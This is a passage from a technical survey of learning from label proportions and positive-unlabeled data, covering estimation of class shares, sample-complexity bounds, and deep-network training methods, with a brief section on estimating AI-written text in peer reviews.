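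Other estimators replace irreducibility with a different assumption. For example, suppose that fever and cough occur independently within each class, and that each affects 80% of sick patients and 40% of healthy patients. If 30% of the unlabeled patients are sick, then 52% have a fever, 52% have a cough, and 30.4% have both. Among sick patients, 64% have both, so the upper bound on the share of sick patients is 0.304/0.64 = 47.5%, well above the true 30%.

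- The highest posterior in this population is 0.3 × 0.64/0.304 = 63%, for patients with both symptoms. Multiplying the bound by it gives 30%. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, attribute a condition of this kind to Zhu and colleagues (2023) and object that the highest posterior is usually unavailable.
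- Hirose and colleagues themselves assume that two features are independent within a class. In the example, subtracting 47.5% of sick patients from the unlabeled set leaves a remainder in which 27% have a fever and 27% have a cough, but nobody has both. Subtracting 30% leaves 40% with each symptom and 16% with both, as independence requires, and no other amount does. Their estimator looks for this amount, and it also works for two mixed sets with unknown shares.
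- *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) restricts the ratio between the two class distributions to a flexible but additive form, and proves that this determines π.

Healthy patients with a cold often have both a fever and a cough, so independence could fail in this example. But Hirose and colleagues also developed tests that can detect violations of independence from unlabeled data, and they know of no such test for irreducibility.

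Errors in π do not always harm the classifier. Kiryo and colleagues trained with values of π from 20% too low to 20% too high. Underestimates did more damage than overestimates, and the highest value worked best on the animal and vehicle photographs. They suggest that an overestimate strengthens the correction against overfitting. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove upper and lower bounds on the number of positive and unlabeled examples a learner needs when π is unknown.

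### Pairing many bags

In LLP, the class shares are given, so π is not a problem, but there are usually more than two bags. Clayton Scott and Jianxin Zhang's *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) divides the bags into pairs and treats each pair as a *mutual contamination model*, in which two samples are each meant to contain one class but also contain some of the other. For the two clinics, the "sick" sample is 20% healthy and the "healthy" sample is 30% sick. Each pair gives an estimate of the classifier's loss, and training minimizes a weighted sum of these estimates.

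They minimize the average of the error rates on the two classes, as in the formula for D above. This average does not depend on a base rate, so pairs with different mixes can contribute to the same sum. If the cutoff for the blood marker is 4, the error rate in each class is 16%, and guessing a patient's clinic from the marker is wrong 33% of the time. For clinics with 51% and 50% sick patients, the same cutoff is wrong 49.7% of the time, so the estimate for that pair is almost pure noise and should get very little weight. All else being equal, weights proportional to (a − b)² would give the most precise sum.

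Zhang, Yutong Wang and Scott (2022), in *Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise*, treat a bag's identity as an incorrect label. If the two clinics are equally large, 73% of all sick patients are in clinic 1, along with 22% of all healthy ones. A network that gives a patient a probability h of being sick therefore implies a probability of

0.73h + 0.22(1 − h)

that the patient comes from clinic 1. Training adjusts the network until these implied probabilities predict the clinics as well as possible, which happens when h is the posterior for the two clinics combined. The method needs only an ordinary loss and no negative weights, so the estimated risk cannot go below zero. With more than two classes, it uses groups of as many bags as there are classes.

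Both methods need bags from populations with different class proportions. Random bags all come from one population, so a = b = p, and the formulas for p₊ and p₋ divide by zero. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the method of Lu and colleagues would fail on random bags, and note that pairing depends heavily on differences between bags.

An analyst could instead use the observed proportions, which vary between random bags. Given its number of positives, a random bag is still a mixture of draws from p₊ and p₋, so the estimates remain correct on average. But, as with the mean map, using more random bags can improve the estimates, while using larger ones can't. The guarantees for a fixed pair of sets require a − b to stay the same as the sets grow.

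### Estimating AI-written text in peer reviews

Estimating a group's share of positives can be much easier than identifying which members are positive. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human-written sentences and 3% of AI-written ones, and 10% of 100,000 sentences are AI-written. The word then occurs in about 1.2% of the sentences, and solving for the AI-written share gives 10% with a standard error of 1.7 points. But a sentence with the word has only a 25% chance of being AI-written, and one without it has a 9.8% chance, so the word alone can't identify any AI-written sentence with confidence.

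Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used this idea with many words at once. They estimated word frequencies from reviews written before ChatGPT and from reviews they generated with a language model. They then found the share of AI text that made the words in a new set of reviews most likely. Because they had samples of both classes, they didn't need irreducibility, only word frequencies that differed between the classes. In tests on mixtures with known shares, their estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. For four AI conferences after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that between 6.5% (the robotics conference CoRL) and 16.9% (the language-processing conference EMNLP) of the review text was substantially modified or produced by a language model. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

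These estimates assume class-conditional invariance, meaning that reviewers' AI-written text resembles the text the researchers generated and that human writing has not changed since the earlier reviews. If people start using words such as "meticulous" because they picked them up from chatbots, the estimate rises even though no model wrote the text. The tests on known mixtures cannot detect this, because the researchers made those mixtures from the same kinds of generated text and earlier human writing.

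In 2025, Liang and colleagues applied the method to more than a million scientific papers and preprints and estimated that the share in computer science had reached 22% by September 2024. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the detection company Pangram had classified 21% of the peer reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated. Pangram labels each review and counts the results, so its total depends on how often its detector mislabels a review. The two figures do not show how much AI use grew, because Pangram counts whole reviews and Liang and colleagues estimate a share of sentences.

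## Consistency and sample complexity

To guarantee that an LLP method works, one must prove that a small error on bag proportions implies a small error on instances, and determine how much data the method needs. A method's *sample complexity* is the number of training instances, n = mk for m bags of size k, needed for a regret of at most β with high probability. For random bags, researchers now know how this number grows with k.

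### From bag error to instance error

*On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) analyzes *empirical proportion risk minimization* (EPRM), which chooses the classifier whose predicted proportions are closest to the known proportions in the training bags. Proportion-SVM does the same but also favors wide margins.

Their first step concerns new bags. Let d be the *VC dimension* of the class H, which is the largest number of instances that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average proportion error on new bags exceeds the error on the training bags by at most ε if

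m ≥ (64/ε²)·(2d·ln(12k/ε) + ln(4/δ)).

The bag size appears in the formula only inside a logarithm. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 940,000 bags of 10 or 1.5 million bags of 1,000. Such worst-case numbers are usually far too high, but they show that making the bags a hundred times larger raises the number required by only 63%. The bags must be independent of each other, but the members of a bag may depend on each other in any way, so the result also applies to precincts and lung regions.

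The second step uses the error in bag proportions to bound the error in instance labels. Suppose a bag of 100 has 5 positives and a classifier's predicted proportion is off by at most 2 percentage points. The classifier labels at most 7 instances positive, so it wrongly flags at most 7 negatives. It can also miss at most 5 positives, so at least 88 labels are correct. In general, if the rarer class makes up at most a share u of the bag and the proportion error is at most ε, the share of correct labels is at least 1 − 2u − ε.

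This guarantee is modest, because in a bag of 100 instances with 5 positives, labeling every instance negative already gets 95 right. The result is useful only when some bags are nearly all positive and others nearly all negative, so that no constant answer fits them all. Yu and colleagues also proved that the guarantee cannot be improved without further assumptions, since a classifier can miss all 5 positives, label 5 negatives as positive instead, and still match the proportion exactly. When every bag is half positive, the guarantee disappears, because a classifier that reverses every true label matches the proportion in every bag while getting every label wrong.

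Random bags are more favorable because their proportions vary and mistakes seldom cancel in every bag. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 2% of instances, with misses and false alarms equally common. It makes no mistakes in 81.7% of random bags of ten, and one miss cancels one false alarm in another 0.8%, so it matches the proportion exactly in 82.5% of bags. When the base rate p is 1/2, a classifier that gets every label wrong matches the proportion in 25% of bags. Yu and colleagues calculated this relationship for other bag sizes and tolerances. Above a certain share of matched bags, more matches always mean fewer wrong labels, whatever the base rate.

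Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, turned this into a learning guarantee for noiseless labels, where some classifier in H makes no mistakes at all. Their proof uses parity. If a classifier mislabels an odd number of instances in a bag, its total must be wrong. A classifier that is wrong about 1% of instances makes an odd number of mistakes in at least 9% of random bags of ten and 43% of random bags of 100, so larger bags make small errors easier to detect. Choosing the classifier that matches the most bags therefore needs only about

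(d·log k·log(1/β) + log(1/δ))/β

bags. The proof requires bags of at least 11 and a small β, and it assumes that H contains the reverse of each of its classifiers. Noiseless labels are the main restriction, because two voters or two shoppers with identical records often behave differently.

### When matching proportions selects the wrong classifier

With noisy labels, exact matching can need a very large number of bags. Suppose all instances have the same features, 60% are positive, and H contains only "always positive" and "always negative". Each classifier matches a bag only if every label in the bag is the one it predicts. With bags of size k = 20, an all-positive bag appears about once in 27,000, so exact matching usually can't distinguish the two classifiers, although the average proportion over a few bags would show which is better.

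Measuring the squared difference between the two proportions avoids this problem but creates another, as Li and colleagues show with a population of three equally common cases: feature a with a positive label, feature a with a negative label, and feature b with a positive label. A classifier that labels only a as positive is wrong about two thirds of instances, while one that labels only b as positive is wrong about one third. For random bags of ten, however, the expected squared difference is 0.067 for the worse classifier and 0.133 for the better one, so minimizing it over more bags makes choosing the worse classifier more certain.

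The reason is an identity for the expected bag loss. Write h̄ for a model's average prediction in a bag and E h for its average over the population. The difference h̄ − α is the average of the k individual errors h(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Its square contains k squared errors, each with expected value L(h), and k(k − 1) products of errors on two different instances. In random bags the two instances are independent, so each product has the expected value (E h − p)². Dividing by k² gives

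E[(h̄ − α)²] = L(h)/k + ((k − 1)/k)·(E h − p)².

In the example, p is 2/3. The worse classifier also labels two thirds of instances positive, so its second term is zero. The better one labels one third positive, so its second term is 0.9 × (1/3)² = 0.1.

The second term depends only on the model's base rate and has k − 1 times the weight of the instance loss. At k = 101, a model whose average prediction is off by 5 percentage points incurs a penalty of 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, which equals the square loss of a model that always predicts 1/2. The two terms do not conflict in the realizable case, because the posterior η minimizes the instance loss and has the right base rate. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why proportion matching works well with neural networks, which are often flexible enough to come close to η.

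Otherwise, the analyst can remove the second term. The *debiased square loss* is

k·(h̄ − α)² − (k − 1)·(E h − p)²,

and its expected value is L(h) for every model. The average prediction E h needs only unlabeled features, and p is the average of the known proportions. In the example, the debiased loss averages 2/3 for the worse classifier and 1/3 for the better one.

### A stand-in label for any loss

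The debiased square loss handles one kind of loss. In 2023, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used the stand-in label ỹ = kα − (k − 1)p to estimate any loss, in a method they call EasyLLP. Since y is 0 or 1, the loss on an instance is ℓ⁻ + y·(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻), where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are again the losses for a positive and a negative label. In random bags, ỹ has the same expected value as y, so

ℓ⁻ + ỹ·(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) = ỹ·ℓ⁺ + (1 − ỹ)·ℓ⁻

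has the right expected value for any model and any loss. The same substitution works for gradients, so standard training programs can use it.

The price is variance. For an instance with features x, ỹ contains its own label and those of k − 1 independent bagmates, so

Var(ỹ | x) = η(1 − η) + (k − 1)p(1 − p).

With k = 10 and p = 0.3, a bag with no positives gives each member the stand-in label −2.7, and a bag with ten positives gives each member 7.3. For an instance with η = 0.8, the variance of the stand-in label is 0.16 + 9 × 0.21 = 2.05, compared with 0.16 for the true label. Estimating the posterior of such instances with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 true labels or 820 stand-in labels from different bags.

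Busa-Fekete and colleagues started from a noisier version that gave each instance a random label, positive with probability α, and corrected the resulting loss. The variance of this corrected loss grows with k². Replacing the random label with its expected value reduced the growth to k. Averaging over the members of a bag does not remove this growth, because they all share one ỹ. For example, a model that predicts 0.3 for everybody when p = 0.3 has a true cross-entropy loss of 0.61. EasyLLP's estimate of this loss from one bag of 100 is correct on average but has a standard deviation of 3.9.

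Training only requires the learner to compare models, and much of this noise cancels in the comparison. In an example by Li and colleagues with p = 1/2 and bags of two, a perfect classifier's estimated error rate is −1/2 in every pure bag and +1/2 in every mixed one. Its true error rate is zero, but estimating that to within β takes about 1/β² bags. The estimates for other classifiers contain much of the same noise, and subtracting one estimate from another removes the shared part. Li and colleagues proved that with noiseless labels, EasyLLP's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/m, even though its estimates of the loss converge only in proportion to 1/√m.

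### How many instances each method needs

The table gives the number of instances sufficient for regret β, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the model class.

| Method | Loss | General case | Realizable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, for comparison | Square | 1/β² | 1/β |
| EasyLLP (2023) | Any bounded loss | k²/β² | No separate bound in 2023 |
| Exact proportion matching (2024) | Classification error | No useful guarantee | k/β, noiseless labels only |
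| Debiased square loss (2024) | Classification error | k³/β² | k³/β, noiseless labels only |
| Centered and clipped square loss (2025) | Square | k/β² | k/β |

For k = 100 and β = 0.01, the bound in the general case is 100 million instances for EasyLLP and one million instances, or 10,000 bags, for the centered method. The bound for individual labels is 10,000 labels. In the last row, k cancels out of the number of bags, so a bag of any size is about as useful as one labeled instance.

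Two entries need qualification. The first version of the EasyLLP paper stated that sample complexity is k times that of learning from individual labels, but its regret bound for gradient descent, roughly √(k/m), implies k/β² bags and therefore k²/β² instances. The k³ factor in the bound for the debiased square loss comes from the proof rather than the method. Li and colleagues point out that with noiseless labels this loss selects the same classifiers as exact matching, for which they had already proved a much better bound.

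### Centering and clipping

In 2025, Busa-Fekete and colleagues improved the debiased square loss by removing a source of noise. Let b = E h − p be the error in the model's base rate, and let

S = Σᵢ [(h(xᵢ) − E h) − (yᵢ − p)]

be the bag's total error after *centering*, which means subtracting the population average from each prediction and each label. Then h̄ − α = S/k + b, and the debiased square loss becomes

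S²/k + 2bS + b².

The middle term averages zero because S does, so it adds only noise. If σ² is the variance of a single instance's error, its standard deviation is 2|b|σ√k. With b = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and k = 100, that is 1, much more than the loss itself. Busa-Fekete and colleagues leave the term out and use

S²/k + b².

This estimate is still unbiased. S is a sum of k independent centered errors, each with variance σ², so the expected value of S²/k is σ². Adding the squared mean of an uncentered error gives the expected squared error L(h). The noise in the remaining terms no longer grows with k, because S is typically about σ√k, so S²/k is about σ² for any bag size.

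They checked this on a simulated population where x is uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior is x², and the model predicts x, which has a loss of 1/6. For both older methods, the variance of the loss estimate from one bag rose linearly with k. For the centered loss, the variance stayed at 0.034 until k = 256, where it rose to 0.055. It rose because they estimated the average prediction from the other bags in each batch of 1,024 instances, and a batch contained only four bags of that size.

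The proof also needs *clipping*. Although S²/k is usually small, it could in principle reach 4k, and the inequality behind the bound depends on the largest possible value as well as on the variance. The clipped loss replaces S²/k with zero in any bag where |S| exceeds

√(8k·ln(2/θ)), with θ = β/(16k²).

Bags whose |S| exceeds the limit are so rare that dropping them changes the comparison of two models by at most β/(2k). For k = 1,000 and β = 0.01, the limit is 418, while |S| is typically around 16 when σ = 0.5. Clipping lowers the largest possible S²/k from 4,000 to 175 and affects practically no real bag. Busa-Fekete and colleagues left clipping out of their experiments because it adds a parameter to tune and the method worked well without it.

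The realizable case needs about 1/β bags rather than 1/β² because the variance of the loss difference shrinks with β. Detecting a difference of β between two average losses takes about v/β² bags, where v is the variance of the difference in one bag. When H contains η, a model with regret β is close to η, so the two have similar losses on the same bag. Then v is about β times a logarithm, which gives about 1/β bags up to that logarithm. When H does not contain η, v also includes the average squared distance between η and the best model in H. This distance stays the same as β shrinks, so the method needs about 1/β² bags.

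### Why a bag is worth only one label

To prove that no method can do better than k/β in general, Busa-Fekete and colleagues considered a learner that must choose between two models. The feature x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the first model, η(1) = 1/2 + √β/2 and η(0) = 1/2 − √β/2, and under the second model these values are swapped. Choosing the wrong model gives a regret of exactly β. Half of all instances are positive under both models, so the overall number of positives does not help the learner tell them apart.

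If β = 0.04, the posteriors are 0.6 and 0.4. A typical random bag of 100 has an uneven split, such as 55 instances with x = 1 and 45 with x = 0. The first model predicts 55 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.4 = 51 positives, and the second predicts 49. The actual count has a standard deviation of 4.9, so the predictions are 0.41 standard deviations apart. A typical bag of 10,000 has a split of 5,050 to 4,950. The predictions are then 5,010 and 4,990 and the standard deviation is 49, so they are again 0.41 standard deviations apart. For a single labeled instance with x = 1, the predictions are 0.6 and 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, which also gives 0.41.

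The formal proof is based on how much information each bag gives about which model is true. The proportion of a bag of 100 has about 4.4 bits of entropy, but nearly all of it is noise from individual labels. As k grows, the information about the true model approaches −½·log₂(1 − β) bits per bag, or about 0.029 for β = 0.04, which is about as much as one labeled instance gives. Choosing the true model 95% of the time requires at least 0.71 bits, so about 25 bags are necessary regardless of their size, and the total number of instances must grow in proportion to k/β. The argument applies to large bags and noisy labels, and it does not contradict the bound for exact matching.

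It also doesn't apply to every pair of models. If one model predicts 0.6 for everyone and the other 0.4, β is again 0.04, but the models predict different totals. The learner can then tell them apart by counting all the positives, however the instances are grouped. For two models whose average predictions differ by Δ, Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that about min(1/Δ², k/β) instances are enough in the realizable case, if k is at least of the order of 1/β. In this example Δ is 0.2, so 1/Δ² is 25. Aggregation therefore requires many more instances only when the models predict the same number of positives but differ on which instances are positive.

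For each bag, their test for two such models checks which model predicts more positives and whether the observed count is above or below the midpoint of the two predictions. It reaches the optimal rate without logarithmic factors. But it compares only two models at a time, and the researchers do not know how to extend it to the non-realizable case, so they developed the centered loss.

### Other losses

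Advertisers usually train on cross-entropy rather than the square loss. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, extended centering to almost any loss. Write g(x) = ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ for the amount by which the loss changes if the label is positive. The expected loss is then

E[ℓ⁻] + p·E[g] + Cov(y, g).

The first two terms require only unlabeled features and the base rate. Bags have to supply only the covariance between the label and g, and

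(α − p)·(Σᵢ g(xᵢ) − k·E[g])

estimates it. Its expected value is the covariance because, in random bags, one member's label is unrelated to another member's features. The first factor shrinks in proportion to 1/√k while the second grows in proportion to √k, so the variance has a limit that does not depend on k. For the model that predicts 0.3 for everybody, g is constant and the second factor is zero. Every bag then gives the exact loss of 0.61, where EasyLLP's estimate had a standard deviation of 3.9.

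Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few extreme predictions can dominate an average. Applebaum and colleagues divide the bags into groups, average the estimates within each group, and take the median of these averages. Their algorithm compares every pair of models this way and eliminates the worse one when the estimated difference exceeds β/2. For bags of size k, it needs about k/β² instances if the losses have finite variance. In the realizable case, it needs about k/β if the loss also has enough curvature, which for cross-entropy requires predictions bounded away from 0 and 1. When bags differ in size, the average size replaces k.

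With more than two classes, the sample complexity depends on which label statistics are available for each bag. Suppose y is the number of purchases after an ad click, from 0 to c − 1. If the data for each bag include how many clicks led to zero purchases, one purchase and so on, the bound for a bounded loss does not depend on c. If they include only the total number of purchases, the bound grows by a factor of c², and the method works only for losses that are linear in y, which excludes multi-class cross-entropy.

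Pairwise elimination is impractical for neural networks, so in their experiments Applebaum and colleagues trained with gradient descent on the centered estimate, which the guarantees don't cover. Plain proportion matching had the lowest loss for small bags, and the new method usually had the lowest for large ones.

### The premise of random bags

The sample sizes in the table, except the comparison with individual labels, assume random, non-overlapping bags. The derivations rely on this assumption to treat the errors of two instances in the same bag as independent. With structured bags, the debiased estimates can assign a wrong model the same loss as the true posterior.

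The fixed pair {a, b} from earlier, with posteriors 0.9 and 0.2, is an example. A model that swaps the two values predicts the same total in every bag and the same base rate as the correct model, so the two have the same centered loss. The swapped model's true regret is 0.7² = 0.49 however many bags there are, so a bound of k/β cannot hold.

Yu and colleagues consider a case between random and fixed bags, where each bag is a random sample of people from one of several sources, such as voters from one of several towns. Their link between matched proportions and correct labels still holds if the classifier labels the right share of people positive in each town. Getting the overall share right is not enough, because a classifier can overestimate the share in one town and underestimate it in another.

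For bags with arbitrary structure, the first step of Yu and colleagues' analysis still holds, so a model that predicts proportions well on enough training bags will also predict them well on new bags of the same kind. However, this does not guarantee that the model will label individual instances accurately. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for moment matching also covers the bags but not the classifier.

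## Training deep networks on bag proportions

Most methods that train neural networks on bags build on *proportion matching*, which Ehsan Ardehaly and Aron Culotta applied to deep networks with several classes in 2017. For q classes, the network gives each instance probabilities h₁(x), …, h_q(x) that add up to 1. It computes them from q scores by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum, an operation called the *softmax*. If h̄_c is the average of h_c over the bag, the loss is

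−Σ_c α_c log h̄_c.

As Tsai and Lin note, for bags of one instance this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

### One training step

In a two-class example, a bag of four has α = 3/4, and the network currently gives its members probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of being positive.

1. The average output is h̄ = 0.5, so the loss is −0.75 ln 0.5 − 0.25 ln 0.5 = 0.69. The lowest possible loss for this bag is 0.56, at h̄ = 0.75.
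2. The derivative of the loss with respect to each member's output is (h̄ − α)/(k·h̄(1 − h̄)) = −0.25/(4 × 0.25) = −0.25.
3. Multiplying by h(1 − h) gives the derivative with respect to each member's score, which is −0.023, −0.060, −0.053 and −0.040.
4. Backpropagation converts these into changes of the network's weights. If the scores could move freely by four times these amounts, the outputs would become 0.91, 0.66, 0.35 and 0.23, with an average of 0.53.

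The formula in step 2 depends on the outputs only through the bag's average, so its derivative is the same for every member's output. With q classes, the derivative for class c is −α_c/(k·h̄_c). Scores near the decision boundary move the most, but only because the softmax is steepest there. If the true labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, proportion matching raises the fourth output, whereas training on individual labels would lower it.

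The network can still learn because it uses the same weights for every bag. Some updates push the prediction for a cat image away from "cat", but random bags that contain the image have slightly more cats than average, so over many bags the average push is toward "cat". Recent experiments use 1,024 images per update, split into 64 bags of 16 or 8 bags of 128.

This signal is weak, and a flexible network can lower the loss without it. In the bag of four, an output of 0.75 for every member gives the same loss as the correct answers 1, 1, 1 and 0. A network that can memorize its training data could output each bag's proportion for all its members, which would minimize the loss on the whole training set without distinguishing any two members of a bag.

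With random bags, a network can get close to a perfect classifier's loss without even memorizing the training data. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the network predicts 10% for each class on every image. Its loss is about 0.3 higher than a perfect classifier's with bags of 16 images, and only 0.04 higher with bags of 128. With individual labels, the difference would be 2.3.

Tsai and Lin found a measure that detects such outputs. To choose training settings without labeled data, they compared predicted and known proportions on held-out bags. When they averaged the predicted probabilities in each bag, the error in the proportions was an unreliable guide to the error on individual images, with correlations between −0.50 and 0.90 across six combinations of dataset and bag type. When they first rounded each prediction to its most likely class, the correlations were between 0.67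 and 0.99. Rounding helps in the bag of four because an output of 0.75 for everybody then predicts 100% positives instead of 75%.

### Pseudo-labels that respect the proportion

A *pseudo-label* is a network's own prediction used as a training target. The alternating solver for proportion-SVM already worked this way. Pseudo-labels give each member of a bag its own target, and methods differ in how they combine the network's predictions with α. The choices for the bag of four are as follows.

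| Source of the targets | Targets for the four members |
|---|---|
| The more likely class for each member | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| The most likely labeling with three positives | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Optimal transport with smoothing | 0.97, 0.86, 0.65, 0.52 |
| Exact probability, given that three are positive | 0.98, 0.91, 0.67, 0.44 |

The first row ignores the proportion, so at least one of its labels must be wrong.

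*Deep multi-class learning from label proportions* (Dulac-Arnold, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2019) uses *optimal transport*, the problem of moving goods from suppliers to buyers at the lowest cost. Each instance supplies one label, class c receives kα_c of them, and the cost of moving a label from x to class c is −log h_c(x). A smoothing term makes the solution fast to compute and spreads each instance's label over several classes. With two classes and a smoothing weight of 1, the solution multiplies every member's odds of being positive by the same factor, 4.25 in the bag of four, so that the targets add up to three. The paper's version, ROT, matches the proportions only approximately. More computation can bring it closer, but on one benchmark with bags of 16, going from 3 to 75 rounds of rescaling increased training time per epoch from 41 to 60 seconds.

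Tsai and Lin objected that wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves, because training makes the network more confident in whatever it already predicts. They instead used *consistency regularization*, which needs no pseudo-labels. For each image, the method searches within a small radius for the change that alters the predicted probabilities most, and adds a penalty for the difference between the predictions for the original and changed images. The weight of this penalty rises during training, since early predictions are poor.

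The penalty moves the decision boundary away from regions with many images. In a demonstration with five bags of 20 points from two interleaved half-moons, proportion matching alone gave a poor boundary, and adding the penalty separated the moons. On CIFAR-10 with random bags of 64, the penalty improved accuracy only slightly, to 72.5%, compared with 70.7% for proportion matching alone and 62.9% for ROT. Like proportion-SVM, the penalty assumes that the classes form separate clusters.

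Tianhao Ma is the first author of four recent papers on training networks from proportions, including the one on moment matching, so the names of the methods are a better guide than the authors' names. The earliest method is L²P-AHIL. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Forming Auxiliary High-confident Instance-level Loss to Promote Learning from Label Proportions*, observed that as bags grow, the network's predictions become too evenly spread over the classes and the pseudo-labels become less accurate. L²P-AHIL uses the most likely class as the pseudo-label but multiplies its loss by two weights. If H is the entropy of the network's prediction for an instance, the first weight is

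exp(−H²/β_i),

which is close to 1 for a confident prediction. The second weight compares the bag's predictions for class c with its known number of members, n_c = kα_c. The method divides the members' probabilities for class c by their sum and computes the entropy H_c of the result. If exactly n_c members had probability 1 and the others 0, H_c would be log n_c, so the weight is

exp(−(H_c − log n_c)²/β_b).

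The constants β_i and β_b control how quickly the weights fall. With both set to 1, the pseudo-labels 1, 1, 0, 0 in the bag of four get total weights of 0.88, 0.62, 0.16 and 0.18. Both negative pseudo-labels get low weights because the bag has only one negative and the network spreads the probability of being negative over three members.

LLP-DC, introduced by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, instead makes the pseudo-labels match the proportions exactly by choosing the most likely labeling with the right number of members in every class. For two classes this only requires sorting, as in proportion-SVM. For more classes it requires solving a network-flow problem, in which one unit flows from each instance to a class, exactly kα_c units flow into class c, and the sum of −log h_c(x) over the chosen routes is minimized. The time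 this takes grows with k²q², whereas the number of labelings grows exponentially with k. Training ignores pseudo-labels with a predicted probability below 0.6. In the bag of four, this removes the third member's positive label, which has a probability of 0.3.

Both methods keep proportion matching as a second loss. They also use a technique from semi-supervised learning, in which the model's prediction for a lightly altered image (shifted or flipped) becomes the training target for a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

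L²P-AHIL and LLP-DC have large reported gains over proportion matching. On CIFAR-100 with random bags of 128, proportion matching reached 25.9% accuracy, ROT 11.0%, L²P-AHIL 72.2% and LLP-DC 73.3%, while training on all individual labels reached 79.9%. LLP-DC was more accurate than L²P-AHIL in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and bag size, although the LLP-DC paper's summary describes the improvement as consistent. The paper also calls the time needed to generate pseudo-labels negligible, but an epoch on CIFAR-100 took 51 to 57 seconds with LLP-DC, compared with 37 to 40 with L²P-AHIL.

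Some of the gain over proportion matching probably comes from the distorted copies, which that baseline did not use. But distorted copies are not enough by themselves. Ma and colleagues combined proportion matching with SoftMatch, a semi-supervised method whose pseudo-labels do not have to agree with the proportions. The combination reached 80.1% on CIFAR-100 at k = 16 but only 2.4% at k = 32.

Alain Rakotomamonjy, Maxime Vono and Liva Ralaivola presented a different approach, *particle flow*, at ICML 2026. Their method, FlowLLP, places artificial points, called particles, in a space of learned features and gradually moves them until they can serve as labeled examples of each class. The classifier then trains on both these examples and the proportions. The moment-matching study by Ma and colleagues ran FlowLLP with 1,000 particles per class. Its average accuracy was below that of proportion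 matching in all nine combinations of dataset and bag type, for example 73.6% against 79.7% on CIFAR-10 with random bags. A competing group ran this test, although they followed the official implementation.

### The likelihood of the counts

Proportion matching uses only the average of the network's outputs, but the outputs also imply a probability for every possible count of positives in the bag. If the labels are independent given the features, the count is a sum of independent yes-or-no draws with different probabilities, so it follows a *Poisson binomial distribution*. For the bag of four, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 positives are 2%, 25%, 46%, 23% and 3%. *Fast learning from label proportions with small bags* (2021) trains a network by maximizing the probability of the observed count, as Zhang and colleagues do for aggregates in general.

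For the observed count of three, the loss is −ln 0.23 = 1.47. Its gradient pushes each member's score by the exact probability in the last row of the table minus the current output, or 0.08, 0.31, 0.37 and 0.24. The likelihood also distinguishes between outputs that proportion matching scores equally. Outputs of 0.75 for every member give three positives a probability of 42%, while outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give them 100%.

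Overconfident predictions do not generally increase the likelihood. If every member really has a 75% chance of being positive, similar bags will sometimes have two or four positives, and a network that always outputs three ones and a zero would assign those counts zero probability.

With two classes, the distribution of class counts in a bag of k instances is easy to compute by adding one instance at a time, which takes about k²/2 steps. With q classes, the counts follow a *Poisson multinomial distribution*, which gives a probability to every possible vector of class counts. The fastest exact method that Ma and colleagues cite takes on the order of k^(q−1) log k operations. For k = 64 and q = 10, that is about 10¹⁷ operations per bag, and this must be computed for every bag in every epoch of training.

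Ma, Wei Wang and three co-authors avoided this problem with *proportional value classification*, which they presented at ICLR in 2026. Their method considers each class in turn against all the others. A bag of 64, for example, can contain 0 to 64 cats, and the network's cat probabilities imply a Poisson binomial distribution over these 65 counts. Training treats each count as a class and the observed count as the correct answer.

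The separate distributions lose the connections between classes. They include that a bag has 10 cats and 7 dogs, but not that the same photograph cannot be both. In the moment-matching study, the method did better than proportion matching with 10 classes, with an average accuracy on random bags of 82.7% against 79.7%. With 100 classes it did worse, at 46.8% against 52.4%. The study suggests that separating one class from 99 others is too unbalanced a task. It also mentions rounding errors in the fast Fourier transform, which the method uses to compute very small probabilities.

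### Moment matching

Moment matching, or LLP-MM, keeps the classes together but compares summaries of the count distribution instead of the whole distribution. The first-order summary is α itself, so proportion matching is the simplest case. The second-order summary is a matrix with the chance that two different members, drawn at random from the bag, belong to classes c and d. With n_c = kα_c again, its entries are

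n_c·n_d/(k(k − 1)) for two different classes, and n_c(n_c − 1)/(k(k − 1)) for the same class twice.

For k = 4 and counts (3, 1), there are 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs of members. The table compares the target with two possible sets of outputs.

| Classes of the two members | Target | Every output 0.75 | Outputs 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 3 × 2/12 = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Positive, negative | 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
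| Negative, positive | 1 × 3/12 = 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Negative, negative | 1 × 0/12 = 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The network's entries come from multiplying the outputs for each pair of different members and averaging the products. An output of 0.75 for every member matches the proportion but implies a 6% chance that both members of a pair are negative, which is impossible in a bag with one negative. The target matrix contains no information beyond α, because α and k determine all of its entries, but matching it constrains the outputs more than matching their average does.

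Higher orders describe three or more members in the same way. LLP-MM compares the network's probabilities with the target at each order up to a maximum s and averages the s cross-entropy losses.

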